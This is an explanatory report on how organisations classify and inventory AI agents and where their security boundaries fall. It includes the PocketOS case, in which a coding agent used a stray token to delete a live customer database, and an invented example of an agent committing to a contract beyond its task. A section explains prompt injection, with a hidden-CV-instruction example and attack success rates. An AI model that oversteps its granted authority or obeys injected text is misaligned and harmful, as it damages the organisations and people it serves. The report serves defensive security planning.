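# Internal, inter-departmental and external AI agents: how enterprises classify them and where their security boundaries fall

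## What an enterprise AI agent is and how it gets access

An AI agent is a language model placed in software that lets it plan, use tools and act over several steps towards a goal. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. The surrounding software turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file, querying a database or sending a message. Companies and public bodies use agents to process documents, answer questions from staff and customers, and write code. Some agents serve a single department, others work across several or deal with the public, and some belong to suppliers or customers.

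An agent needs access to be useful. For example, it can't pay an invoice without access to the payment system, but that access also lets it make payments by mistake. Security specialists controlled what programs could access long before language models existed, and most of the terms organisations now apply to agents come from that work.

### The loop, the model and the harness

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a system that works in a loop. The agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts with the tools it has, observes the result, and repeats. A program that sends a document to a language model once and files the summary is not an agent under this definition, because it has no such loop. The study uses words like "plan" to mean that the system produces output that would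 count as planning if a person had produced it, without implying that the system understands.

The model does the planning, and software called the harness runs the loop. To process an invoice, for example, the harness gives the model the task and a list of available tools, and the model replies with text requesting the matching purchase order. The harness looks it up and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next request. Reid and colleagues use a separate word, scaffold, for the code that supplies tools and memory, while OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security managers, treats the link to the tools as part of the harness.

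This arrangement matters for security in two ways. First, the model never accesses the company's systems directly, so ordinary software can check each request before it is carried out, if someone has set it up to do so. OpenAI warns that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent from the machine it runs on. Second, everything the agent reads reaches the model as text, whether it is an order from the user or a line in a stranger's email.

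An agent's parts can also run in different places. If the harness runs on an employee's laptop and the model runs on its provider's servers, documents that the agent opens on the laptop may be sent to the provider.

### An invoice and a lapsing subscription

OpenAI uses invoice processing to show how an agent differs from the employees and software that organisations already know how to manage. An employee compares an invoice with the purchase order and vendor record, notices anything odd, and decides whether to go ahead or ask someone. Conventional software matches the invoice against fixed rules and stops when it does not fit them. An agent can interpret the invoice and related correspondence, choose which tools to use, and carry on when information is missing.

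Suppose invoice processing depends on a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse. The employee sees that renewing it is a new commitment and refers the decision to a manager. The conventional program stops because it has no rule for renewals. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription serves its task and try to pay for it. The vendor may well be approved and the amount within the limit, so every component involved would permit the payment, even though a renewal is a contract and nobody gave the agent the job of signing contracts.

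The example is invented and comes from a company that sells agents, so it isn't evidence of how often such things happen. It is useful because it shows how an agent can cause problems without a malfunction or an attack, through the same flexibility that makes it worth having. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to the task and requiring independent approval for any new commitment, so that routine invoices still go through.

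### Identity, credentials, permissions and tokens

Any program goes through roughly the same steps to use a protected system. It has an identity, which is an account that identifies it to the system. It presents a credential, such as a password or cryptographic key, to prove that the identity is its own, and the system checks that proof (authentication). The system then determines what the identity may do (authorisation). *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a permission as a rule allowing one operation or kind of access, and authority as the whole range of resources a party may reach and effects it may produce.

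Programs usually carry a token rather than repeat the full procedure for each request. A token is a string of characters that a server issues and other systems accept as proof of permission. A well-made token has an expiry time and a scope, which lists what the token permits. OAuth 2.0, the common standard for issuing tokens, is already used for much of this work with agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, that OAuth is the primary means of authorising agents in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used interface between agents and tools.

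Many credentials in daily use are cruder. A static API key, for example, is a long-lived secret that a program sends with its requests, and it works for anyone who has it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, points out that such keys often give access to everything a service offers, and that people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an agent with access to the same files can find them.

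NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is still working out how these standards should apply to agents. In November 2026, its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), listed the work as soliciting comments, with no finished guide.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent can act with a user's permissions or with its own. Under delegated access, it has the permissions of the user who called it, so an assistant that analyses customer data for a sales representative can open only the records that the representative may open. According to Microsoft's *What are agent identities*, the user controls which rights pass to the agent. Under own-identity access, the agent has its own account and permissions, regardless of who calls it. Microsoft's *Key concepts* gives the example of an agent that monitors network logs in the background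 with no user present. Microsoft calls this autonomous access.

Neither mode is safer in general. With delegated access, a junior clerk's agent can open only what the clerk can, but a finance director's agent may inherit far more access than its task needs. An agent with its own identity can have a short, fixed list of permissions, but people with fewer permissions than the agent may be able to instruct it. For example, a clerk who cannot open the salary file might ask for its contents from an agent whose account can open it.

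In the standard method of delegation, as *AI Identity* (2026) describes it, the agent presents its own credential together with the user's token and receives a new token that names the user and the agent separately. The system that receives this token can then record that the agent acted on the user's behalf. When employees instead give the agent their own login, which NIST calls a common pattern, the records show only the employee, and nobody can later tell whether the employee or the agent acted.

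### Least privilege, reach and blast radius

Under the long-standing rule of least privilege, each user or program gets only the permissions its task requires. For conventional software, an engineer can read the code and list what it will need. But an agent chooses its steps as it works, and Booth and colleagues pose as an open question how to establish least privilege when the required actions are not fully predictable.

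Zhou and Zhang illustrate the difficulty with the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient. The assistant can produce the report by processing the records locally or by passing them to a hosted service, but using the hosted service discloses the records to another company. If a second agent reviews the draft, the assistant needs authority to share it, and sending the final version takes information outside the organisation. Permission for one step does not cover the next, so an assistant that is allowed to read a document is not automatically allowed to transmit it.

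Each of those points can be a security boundary, meaning a point where a rule outside the agent determines whether data or an action may pass. For example, a payment system can reject any payment above a set limit. Instructing the model to stay under that limit doesn't create a boundary, because the model may fail to follow the instruction.

OpenAI suggests comparing agents by their reachable surface and their blast radius. The reachable surface is all the data, systems, actions and destinations an agent can get to. The blast radius is the harm it could still do with controls enforced. For example, an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies has a wide reachable surface because it reads sensitive records and prepares messages to outsiders. Requiring a person to approve every message shrinks the blast radius, but the records the agent has read could still leave by another permitted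 route. OpenAI therefore advises limiting what such an agent reads as well as what it sends.

### When a valid credential is not authorisation

A credential can permit actions that nobody has authorised, as a case from April 2026 shows. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding agent Cursor in a staging environment, a test copy of its product, when the agent ran into a credential problem. According to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent then found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume, which was deleted in nine seconds, held the live customer database.

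Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, agrees on the central point that the request was authenticated and Railway's interface treated it like any other call. The token covered the customer's entire account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project or to one environment within it. Nobody had asked the agent to delete a database. Crane reported that the backups were erased, while Railway said they only appeared unavailable; Railway did recover the data. Both companies had interests to defend, and the apology the agent wrote afterwards does not establish what happened, because a model can produce a plausible confession without access to what caused its behaviour.

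A token limited to the staging environment would have kept the agent from reaching the live database. Railway's own remedy limits the damage instead. Its dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, and the company has extended the same delay to requests from programs. An agent with too broad a token can still request a deletion, but someone now has time to reverse it. Crane had also written explicit safety rules into the agent's configuration, but they did not prevent the deletion.

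Better tokens would not close the gap completely. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that the established mechanisms determine whether a program may act for a given user on a given resource when a token is issued, but do not control which permitted operations the program may combine or account for what it has already done. For example, an agent may be permitted to read customer records and to send email, even though nobody meant it to email the records.

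### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Other people can also make an agent misbehave, because it takes in text from many sources. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it. The candidate can do this without an account on the system.

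Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers largely fixed by making the database handle commands and data separately. David C argues that this fix won't work for language models, because a model has no separate channel for commands and only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C instead treats the problem as a case of the confused deputy, the security term for a program that has more rights than its caller and is tricked into using them on the caller's behalf. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view a language model is "inherently confusable", so it makes sense to limit the damage the confusion can do.

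*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. Even the lowest rate matters because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, 200 of them at 0.5 per cent would give about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

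Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, found much stronger resistance in one setting, where none of 140 hand-written attacks succeeded against two newer models doing multi-step tasks in a web browser. But when the same models worked as coding agents, hand-written attacks succeeded in up to 100 per cent of trials. Training evidently helps, at least where developers have concentrated it, but an organisation cannot assume that an agent which passed a browser test will also resist attacks when it reads code.

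David C advises judging a design by its worst case, as though the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, and relying on safeguards that do not use a language model. He also passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this means an assistant that reads email from strangers could do only what a stranger is allowed to do, which rules out much of what people want such an assistant for. Most organisations will want to give it more privileges than that, and will then have to rely on the boundaries around the agent to limit what an attacker could do with them.

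Reid and colleagues observe that an organisation fully controls links between its own agents, that contracts or platform terms can govern a link to another organisation, and that a link to an agent on the open web may have no governance at all. For any given agent, the questions are therefore which boundaries it crosses, inside the organisation and around it, and what controls exist at each.

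## Finding the agents and keeping a register

An organisation can't answer those questions about an agent it doesn't know exists, so the work starts with an inventory. Most organisations already list their software and their employees' accounts, but agents can be missing from both lists. An employee can build an agent with a tool the company already pays for, and a supplier can add one to a product through a routine update. An agent in use that the organisation has not approved or recorded is called a shadow agent. The term covers even simple agents, such as an assistant that an employee set up to sort their email and never mentioned.

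The number of agents in a register depends on what counts as one agent. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) describes an agent called Cowork with 58,000 active users inside Microsoft, which could be counted as one agent or 58,000. A practical rule is to make one entry for each distinct set of instructions, tools and permissions. If two departments give the same product access to different systems, the register would then have two entries.

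### Where to look

No single search covers all the places where shadow agents most often emerge. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, asked 418 IT and security professionals where these places were, 51 per cent named internal automation or scripting environments and 47 per cent named language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins. Forty per cent named subscription software with built-in automation, and the same share named workflows created by developers.

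Agent-building platforms are the easiest place to start because they keep their own lists of agents. Microsoft's Agent 365, a product for managing agents, automatically collects records from Microsoft's own building tools and from some other firms' platforms. According to HubSite 365's *Microsoft Agent 365*, the product can also synchronise with registries in Amazon's and Google's clouds. A platform's list includes small agents that employees made for themselves, but it leaves out agents written in ordinary code and everything on platforms that nobody has connected. In autumn 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed another 445 professionals, with funding from the agent-security vendor Zenity, and concluded that most organisations use several platforms and many have no real-time inventory.

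Software subscriptions need a separate check. As Reid and colleagues point out, suppliers are embedding agents in everyday productivity suites, which puts them in front of non-technical staff by default. Purchasing records identify the products but miss free accounts, and a contract from two years ago won't list an agent that the supplier added last month. Someone has to go through each product's settings and ask the supplier what the new feature can access.

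When an employee connects a third-party app to company email, the app usually receives an OAuth token, and the email system keeps a list of the apps that hold one. This list is worth searching because workers give AI tools direct access to email, cloud storage and customer databases, according to *AI Agents at Work 2026*, a survey by the vendor Okta. The list shows what each app is allowed to access, but not whether the app is an agent. It also omits any agent that uses a static API key or an employee's own login.

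Coding agents often run on developers' machines, where they can access the developers' files and credentials. Device-management software can search company laptops for known agent programs and for the configuration files that connect them to tools. HubSite 365 reports that Microsoft's security products can find local agents on Windows, starting with programs such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent. A search for known programs will miss scripts that developers write themselves, and it doesn't cover personal laptops.

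Cloud accounts hold many of the agents that engineers build for wider use. Woo, writing for Orca Security, describes scans of cloud environments at more than 1,200 organisations for AI software packages, AI services, deployed agents and model endpoints (the addresses to which programs send requests for a model). A package alone doesn't prove that an agent exists, because a program that calls a model only once may use the same package. A scanner covers only the accounts connected to it, so it can miss an account that a team opened for a pilot and forgot.

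Network logs can reveal machines that send requests to model providers, including unregistered machines. A company can learn more by routing this traffic through a gateway. *Gravitee launches Gamma as UK AI agents top 713,130* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one that handles calls to models, tools and other agents. However, a gateway records only the traffic that passes through it, and an agent inside a supplier's product normally calls its model from the supplier's servers, bypassing the customer's network. Internet scans can also find agents. Mishcon de Reya's *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments* cites an internet-wide scan in which the security company Bitdefender found more than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed online. Such a scan finds only agents that are reachable from the internet, and each organisation still has to work out which are its own.

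None of these searches reliably shows what an agent is for. Someone usually has to ask the people who use it, and they'll be more forthcoming if reporting an agent doesn't automatically mean losing it. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, a security report from February 2026, advises companies to offer secure alternatives as well as block unauthorised apps.

### What the register records

To sort agents and set their access, the register needs nine facts about each one besides its name. The first three are its owner, governing party and host, which are easy to confuse. The owner is a named person in the organisation who is accountable for the agent. The governing party is the organisation that sets the agent's instructions and permissions and can change or stop it. The host operates the computers the agent runs on. When a company governs an agent that a vendor hosts, the company writes the instructions,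 but its data passes through the vendor's computers.

Agents often have no named owner. *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that only 7 per cent of surveyed organisations had named a single person accountable for their agents' behaviour. The register is stricter, since it requires a name for each agent.

The register also lists who can instruct the agent. Agent 365 records an agent's intended users, but the group able to instruct it may be larger. For example, an agent built for claims staff might accept requests from anyone who can write to a shared mailbox. Outside content that the agent reads belongs in a separate field, because the people who write it have no right to instruct the agent but may still do so through prompt injection.

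The data-read and actions fields should name systems and operations. A reviewer can check an entry such as "reads policy records, creates payment requests, cannot approve them", but "customer data" is too vague to be useful. The credentials field lists each account, key or token with its scope and expiry date, but never the secret itself. It also records whether the agent has delegated or own-identity access. Comparing the credentials with the listed actions shows where an agent could do more than anyone intended, as with the PocketOS token that could delete a live database.

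The last field lists the other agents that each agent can call. An agent with no access to payments may still be able to make a payment through another agent. If nobody knows what belongs in a field, it should be marked "unknown" so that a guess isn't later mistaken for a fact.

### An insurer finds fifteen more agents

In an invented example, an insurer's IT department knows of 25 agents. It searches all six places and gets 64 results. Of these, 38 are agents it already knew of or duplicates of other results, and 11 are not agents at all, such as a script that sends each incoming letter to a model once and files the summary. The remaining 15 are new. Four come from the agent-building platform, four are features of software the insurer already rents, and three hold access grants to staff email or files. Two run on developers' laptops, one runs in an old cloud account, and one appears in the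 network logs. The register now has 40 entries.

The searches found 23 of the 25 agents that the insurer already knew about, or 92 per cent, which gives a rough check on coverage. If they detected unknown agents at the same rate, the 15 they found would be 92 per cent of about 16, leaving one still missing. The number missing is probably higher, since an agent that nobody reported is likely to be harder to find than one that somebody did.

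Three of the entries look like this:

| Field | Claims summariser | Policy assistant | Broker inbox assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| How found | Already known | Already known | Access grant |
| Owner | Claims operations manager | Head of customer service | None; an employee in broker relations installed it |
| Governing party | The insurer | The insurer | A software vendor |
| Host | The insurer's cloud account | A vendor's platform | The software vendor |
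| Who can instruct it | Claims handlers | Anyone using the website's chat | The employee; the vendor, through built-in instructions |
| Data read | Claim files | Product documents; the signed-in customer's policy | The employee's email and calendar; a shared sales folder |
| Outside content taken in | Letters, emails and photographs from claimants and repairers | Customers' messages and uploads | Email from brokers and strangers |
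| Actions | Writes a summary to the claim file | Answers questions; opens service requests | Sends email; books meetings |
| Credentials | Delegated access from the handler | Own account, limited to policy look-ups and service requests | Token with the employee's email, calendar and file permissions; no end date |
| Other agents it can call | None | Complaints router | Unknown |

Only the row on outside content shows that the claims summariser is not purely internal, because claimants and repairers write much of what it reads. The broker inbox assistant needs attention first because it can send email in an employee's name, it reads text that strangers can write, and it has no owner at the insurer. The insurer can either assign it an owner and get answers from the vendor, or withdraw the token.

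### Microsoft's inventory of its own agents

Microsoft has published a good deal about the inventory of its own agents, though it also sells the product it used to compile it. It had more than 100,000 agents when it announced Agent 365 in November 2025. By August 2026, Redmond Channel Partner was reporting hundreds of thousands. Some of that growth may reflect better counting.

Administrators use the registry to find agents that have no owner, are unused or duplicate one another. Automatic collection hasn't produced a finished list, and staff still check its accuracy and take discrepancies to the product teams. Garima Tiwari, a product manager on the project, found that the hardest part was establishing a weekly routine in which IT, security, identity, product and business teams worked from the same facts. Tiwari had expected it to be the technology.

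Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* explains how the number of agents can grow so fast. Any employee may build an agent that only retrieves information, and these simple agents need no review. Custom agents need security, privacy, accessibility and responsible-AI reviews before they go into the company-wide catalogue. Central staff would struggle to register the simple agents by hand, so the register depends on reports from the tools used to build them.

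Entries also go out of date. Microsoft deletes an individual's agents when that person leaves the company, and requires teams to confirm that they are still accountable for the agents they own. Professional developers register each new agent, and Microsoft expects it to comply with policy within 14 days. In its experience, agents tend to fall out of compliance later, when policies change. Only 21 per cent of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's 2026 survey had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and an agent that nobody decommissions keeps its credentials.

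### How many agents there are, and how many go unrecorded

The most widely repeated totals come from Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. In February 2026 it announced that large firms in the US and UK had deployed 3 million agents, a figure it extrapolated from a survey. IT Brief UK's *Half of corporate AI agents running without oversight* (2026) reports that the polling company Opinion Matters questioned 750 senior technology leaders, 500 in the US and 250 in the UK, at organisations with more than 250 employees. The mean was 36.9 agents per firm. According to CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026), Gravitee scaled this up using government estimates of 77,000 US and 8,250 UK businesses of that size. Multiplying the mean by the combined 85,250 firms gives about 3.15 million agents.

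This calculation assumes that the firms polled resemble all the others. A few very large answers can also raise the mean substantially. In a sample of 750, a single firm with 100,000 agents would add about 133 to it. Respondents can report only the agents they know about.

In June Gravitee's total rose to 7,239,650. Mitchell presents this as the number respondents reported, but it appears to come from the same multiplication, which would explain its apparent precision. The UK part, 713,130, is exactly 8,250 times 86.44, and the remainder is exactly 77,000 times 84.76. Gravitee infers that the number of agents is doubling every six months, although some of the rise could come from differences between the two samples. Jitterbit's *The State of Agentic AI & Automation*, another vendor's survey, covered more than 1,500 IT decision-makers in the US, UK and Brazil and found an average of 28 agents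 per firm. That is about a third of Gravitee's June average, even though all the respondents' firms had already begun using AI, which would be expected to raise the number.

Gravitee's figure for oversight is also unclear. In its announcement, Gravitee said that firms do not actively monitor or secure 47 per cent of their agents. CSO Online gives 53 per cent for the same measure, and Quinn, in *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of 'Going Rogue'*, takes 47 per cent as the share that firms do monitor. On either reading, roughly half of agents lack oversight. But CSO Online describes its figure as a mean percentage, and if that is an average across firms, a firm with four agents counts as much as one with 400. In that case the percentage can't be converted into a number of agents, and the headline figure of 1.5 million "at risk of going rogue" has little support.

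An unmonitored agent may still be on somebody's list. A Cloud Security Alliance survey came closer to measuring shadow agents. Token Security, which sells agent-discovery software, paid for the survey and helped write it. 82 per cent of respondents said their organisation had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41 per cent said this had happened more than once. The press release reports this as 82 per cent having unknown agents now, but an agent is no longer unknown once someone finds it. The release also treats the 68 per cent who were confident in their visibility as mistaken. Some of them surely are, but an organisation that searches well will both find agents and have grounds for confidence. The 18 per cent who did not report a discovery may have no shadow agents or may never have looked.

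Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* states that 29 per cent of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work. The figure comes from a Microsoft-commissioned survey of 1,725 data security leaders, conducted by Hypothesis Group in July and August 2025, so it is at best those leaders' view of what employees do. The report's claim that over 80 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use active agents has a firmer basis, because it comes from usage records, but the threshold is low. An agent counted as active if someone had used it, or it had run by itself, at least once in 28 days.

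None of these surveys measures the share of agents that go unrecorded. An organisation can work out its own minimum by comparing the agents its searches find with its old list. The insurer did this and found that at least 15 of its 40 agents, or 38 per cent, had been missing from the list.

### Agents in many departments, and agents that cross them

Estimates of how many organisations use agents across departments vary even more widely, from 3 per cent in AWS's *IDC study* to 16 per cent in Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* and 46 per cent from the research firm EMA. Much of the variation probably comes from wording, because "across departments" can describe two different arrangements.

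A manager could truthfully tell a pollster that the company uses agents across departments under either of two arrangements. The insurer might have one agent summarising claims, another matching invoices in finance and a third answering questions about leave in human resources, with none working across departments. Or it might have a single agent that reads a claim file and then creates a payment request in the finance system. In the second arrangement, a mistake or an attack that starts in claims can end in a payment.

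In late 2025, Anthropic and the research firm Material surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in the US, at companies from startups to large enterprises. Sixteen per cent of respondents had agents running "cross-functional or end-to-end processes spanning multiple teams or business functions". A process shared by two teams within one finance department would fit that description, as might one in which several agents each do one department's part.

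The market-research company IDC surveyed more than 900 organisations in ten countries for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and found 3 per cent "scaling agentic AI across departments". Scaling suggests a broad rollout, so a company with one well-established agent working between claims and finance might not count itself as doing this. Half of the organisations in the same survey had at least ten agents in production. Another IDC presentation, *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026), puts the share of enterprises using agents in production "across multiple business areas" at 21 per cent or more. That is at least seven times the first figure, although the two descriptions sound similar.

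McKinsey avoids the ambiguity by asking about each business function separately. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12 per cent of the 1,719 respondents to the 2026 survey were scaling agents in IT, 11 per cent in knowledge management and 3 per cent in manufacturing. These figures show which functions are scaling agents, but not whether any agent works in more than one.

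Reid and colleagues spoke with selected companies, including insurers, financial firms and online marketplaces. As of mid-2026, they had not seen an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions. This is compatible with the surveys, because Reid and colleagues were looking for links between agents, and a single agent can have access to two departments' systems without such a link. They also noticed that employees' AI assistants can interact without anyone planning it, through shared documents, calendars and code. For example, one department's agent may write a file that another department's agent later reads.

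An organisation can use its register to count the agents whose data or actions involve systems belonging to two or more departments, provided someone also records which department is responsible for each system.

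## Sorting agents as departmental, inter-departmental, external or hybrid

An organisation has to sort agents by what they are connected to, to find out which boundaries they cross. An agent's name and its owner's department are the easiest facts to sort by, but they can mislead. Both make the insurer's claims summariser look purely internal, although outsiders write much of what it reads. No standard defines the categories, and the vendors and researchers who have proposed schemes don't all sort by the same thing.

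A departmental agent is an internal agent that serves one department using that department's data and systems. An agent that drafts budget reports from finance's ledger is one example. An inter-departmental agent reads from or acts in the systems of two or more departments of the same organisation. For example, the insurer's claims payment agent takes the approved amount from a claim record and creates a payment request in the finance system. The claims department owns the agent, but it is inter-departmental because it acts in finance's system.

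Whether an agent is departmental or inter-departmental depends on whose work it does and whose systems it uses, not on which departments its users belong to. An assistant that answers any employee's questions about leave is departmental if it does HR's work and uses only HR's systems. It becomes inter-departmental once it also reads the operations department's shift rotas.

### Two meanings of "external"

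People use "external agent" both for an agent that outsiders use and for one that outsiders govern. *Agent Types*, a guide from the identity software vendor Ping Identity, gives an insurance example of each. In the first, a customer asks the chatbot on an insurer's website to switch their payments from every six months to every month. The chatbot makes the change after the customer approves it through a notification. The insurer created and registered this chatbot and can monitor what it does.

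In the other example, a customer asks a personal assistant such as ChatGPT to look for cheaper car insurance. The assistant requests access to the customer's account with the insurer, and the customer logs in and approves. The assistant then receives a token with minimal permissions and uses it to look up the current rate. The insurer decides what the token permits but does not control the assistant's instructions.

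Two terms avoid the confusion. An external-facing agent, like the chatbot, is governed by the organisation, but people outside it can give the agent instructions. An outside agent, like the personal assistant, accesses the organisation's systems but is governed by someone else, such as a vendor, partner or customer. The insurer can rewrite the chatbot's instructions or take it offline if customers find a way to trick it, but can only restrict or block a customer's assistant that misbehaves.

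Even specialists can easily mix up the two meanings. Another Ping Identity page describes a type of agent that the organisation manages, but one of its examples is an AI adviser or broker "external to the specific platform" that connects to it through public interfaces. The organisation running the platform would not normally govern such an adviser.

For sorting, it is useful to keep "hybrid" for agents that the organisation governs and only its own staff can instruct, but that exchange data, content or actions with the outside. The literal definition, an agent whose owner, host, users, data or actions lie partly inside and partly outside the organisation, is less useful because it covers every external-facing agent and almost every other agent too, since most send text to a model on a provider's servers. External hosting alone need not make an agent hybrid, because the register already records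 the host.

### Five questions

Five questions are enough to place an agent, and the register should hold the answers.

| Question | Answer that changes the category | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs it? | A vendor, partner or customer | Outside |
| Who can instruct it? | People outside the organisation | External-facing |
| Whose data does it read? | Another department's | Inter-departmental |
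| | Another organisation's | Hybrid |
| Whose content does it take in? | Text or files that outsiders wrote | Hybrid |
| Where do its actions land? | In another department's systems | Inter-departmental |
| | Outside the organisation | Hybrid |

An agent is departmental by default, and the widest boundary it crosses sets its category. From narrowest to widest, the categories are departmental, inter-departmental, hybrid, external-facing and outside. The order follows how much control outsiders have. They may supply material to a hybrid agent, but they can instruct an external-facing one, and they set the rules for an outside agent. A wider category is not necessarily more dangerous. A vendor's agent that can read only a public price list is an outside agent, but it could do far less harm than a departmental agent with access to payroll.

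It can be hard to tell who governs an agent that a vendor supplies and a company configures. A practical test is to treat the agent as external if the vendor could change its instructions or permissions without the company's agreement. An agent can still be the company's own if a vendor hosts it. Reid and colleagues treat an organisation and the vendor that runs its agent or model as jointly deploying one agent, which they count as the organisation's own.

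Anyone with a working route to an agent, such as a shared mailbox, can instruct it, even if its designers did not intend them to. If that agent can pass requests to another, they can in effect instruct the second agent too.

Who owns the data and who wrote the content are separate questions because the answers can differ for the same document. A claim file is the claims department's data, but claimants wrote the letters in it. The first question helps identify what the agent could leak, and the second helps identify who could attempt a prompt injection. Customer records that the insurer holds count as the insurer's data, because otherwise nearly every agent at an insurance company would be hybrid.

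Whether an action counts as internal or external depends on where the agent's own step ends. The claims payment agent creates a request in the finance system, and finance pays it through a separate process, so the agent's action stays inside the company. The agent also reads only the approved amount and a few other fields that claims staff have filled in, so no outside text reaches it. If someone later let it read repairers' invoices to check the amounts, it would become hybrid, even though its name, owner and purpose would be the same.

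While an answer is unknown, it is safer to assume the widest plausible one. The organisation should also keep all five answers next to the category, because the category records only the widest boundary the agent crosses. For example, one hybrid agent might read web pages and send nothing out, while another never reads outside text but files reports with a regulator. A hybrid agent may also cross departments, which the label doesn't show.

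### Sorting by who builds the agent and who uses it

Microsoft divides agents into three zones by audience, exposure, complexity and risk, though the zones' names vary between its documents. *Evolving Power Platform Governance for AI Agents* calls them personal productivity, collaboration and enterprise managed, while *Implement a zoned governance strategy* names them after the people who build the agents. *Building trustworthy AI* presents a similar division as low, medium and high risk. *Agent Lifecycle Management and Governance* (Bhusal and Meer, 2026) gives the fullest account of the controls, many of which concern connectors, which are ready-made links to other systems.

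| | Zone 1: personal | Zone 2: team or department | Zone 3: enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the agent | Any employee | Trained employees, with help from a coach | Professional developers and IT |
| What it can connect to | Microsoft's standard connectors, with the user's own permissions | Connectors that the zone's policy allows; approved data that the team shares | Connectors that the zone's policy allows, with extra data-protection controls |
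| How it is released | It stays with its maker | Administrators approve the workspace and limit roles and sharing | An IT administrator approves publication |
| Monitoring | Usage | Usage and security | Usage and security |

The zones suit a company whose employees build many agents, because most agents never need a central review. To limit the risk of letting employees build agents without one, Microsoft's *Evolving Governance*, a set of training slides, proposes two kinds of workspace for the first zone. In one, employees can share their agents with everyone, but the agents use only Microsoft 365 data and can't act autonomously. In the other, an agent can take actions and run autonomously, but only its maker can use it. To share an agent with those abilities, an employee has to leave the first zone.

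The zones don't separate agents that serve the whole company from agents that serve the public. *Evolving Power Platform Governance* puts complex cross-functional agents in the third zone. *Zones and Tiers*, an adaptation for financial firms that isn't Microsoft's own, also puts customer-facing services there. Under that scheme, both kinds get the same treatment, including ten years of audit records and three to six weeks of setup. That may be suitably strict for both, but the zone doesn't show whether people outside the company can instruct the agent. There is also no obvious zone for an agent that a vendor built and governs.

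Microsoft's IT department classifies the company's own agents with a matrix rather than a single label. The matrix covers how widely people share an agent, the tool they built it with, and the sources it draws on. Location can also matter. Microsoft's Employee Self-Service Agent answers questions about IT, HR and facilities. Because it can access sensitive personal information, it needed an additional review by European works councils, which represent employees. Classifying the agent as "enterprise" or "inter-departmental" would not have shown that it needed this review.

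### Sorting by identity and ownership

Security teams often start instead with what account an agent should use and who controls that account. Ping Identity first separates managed agents, which an organisation creates and controls, from unmanaged ones such as a customer's personal assistant. It then divides managed agents into assistants for consumers, assistants for the workforce and "digital workers". A digital worker has its own identity and performs internal tasks with some autonomy. Because the first division is based on governance, this scheme keeps the two meanings of "external" apart better than the others in the group.

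Ping Identity's second page also classifies agents by how they are supervised. An attended agent has a user present who can respond to what it does, whereas an unattended one has to contact a supervisor by some other route. This distinction is useful for any agent, but the scheme doesn't account for departments, so a digital worker that uses only the warehouse's systems is the same type as one that connects the warehouse to finance.

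Mogull (2026), in *Islands of Agents*, sorts agents by how they get their identity. Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, argues that a single identity system can't cover every agent, and describes "islands" that each need their own methods:

- Personal desktop agents run on a user's device and act as that user, usually with the user's own credentials. Coding agents are a narrower kind, although a developer's credentials may reach well beyond the laptop into live cloud systems.
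- SaaS agents live inside rented software, and the software's supplier decides how they get accounts and permissions.
- Enterprise agents run in the organisation's own infrastructure. Some act on behalf of a user, and others have an identity of their own.

Mogull places an agent by asking who its principal is, meaning the person, organisation or system on whose authority it acts, and who controls the identity arrangements. For a SaaS agent, the customer often can't tell whether the principal is the user or the platform. The islands are most useful for choosing technology, because they show which accounts, tokens and logs a security team can work with. They are less useful for deciding what an agent should be allowed to reach, because knowing that it is a SaaS agent doesn't show which other systems it can reach. An agent in Salesforce, for example, may also have links to a company's Slack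 and Google Drive. Mogull recommends solving the problems within each island first and then limiting what can pass between them.

Wing Security's *Rethinking Access, Accountability, and Risk in the Age of AI Agents* sorts agents by owner. Personal agents belong to individual employees, third-party agents belong to vendors, and organisational agents are internal agents that several teams share. Wing Security, which sells security software, considers organisational agents the most dangerous because they often have broad permissions and no clear owner. An employee can then use one to do something that their own account would not allow.

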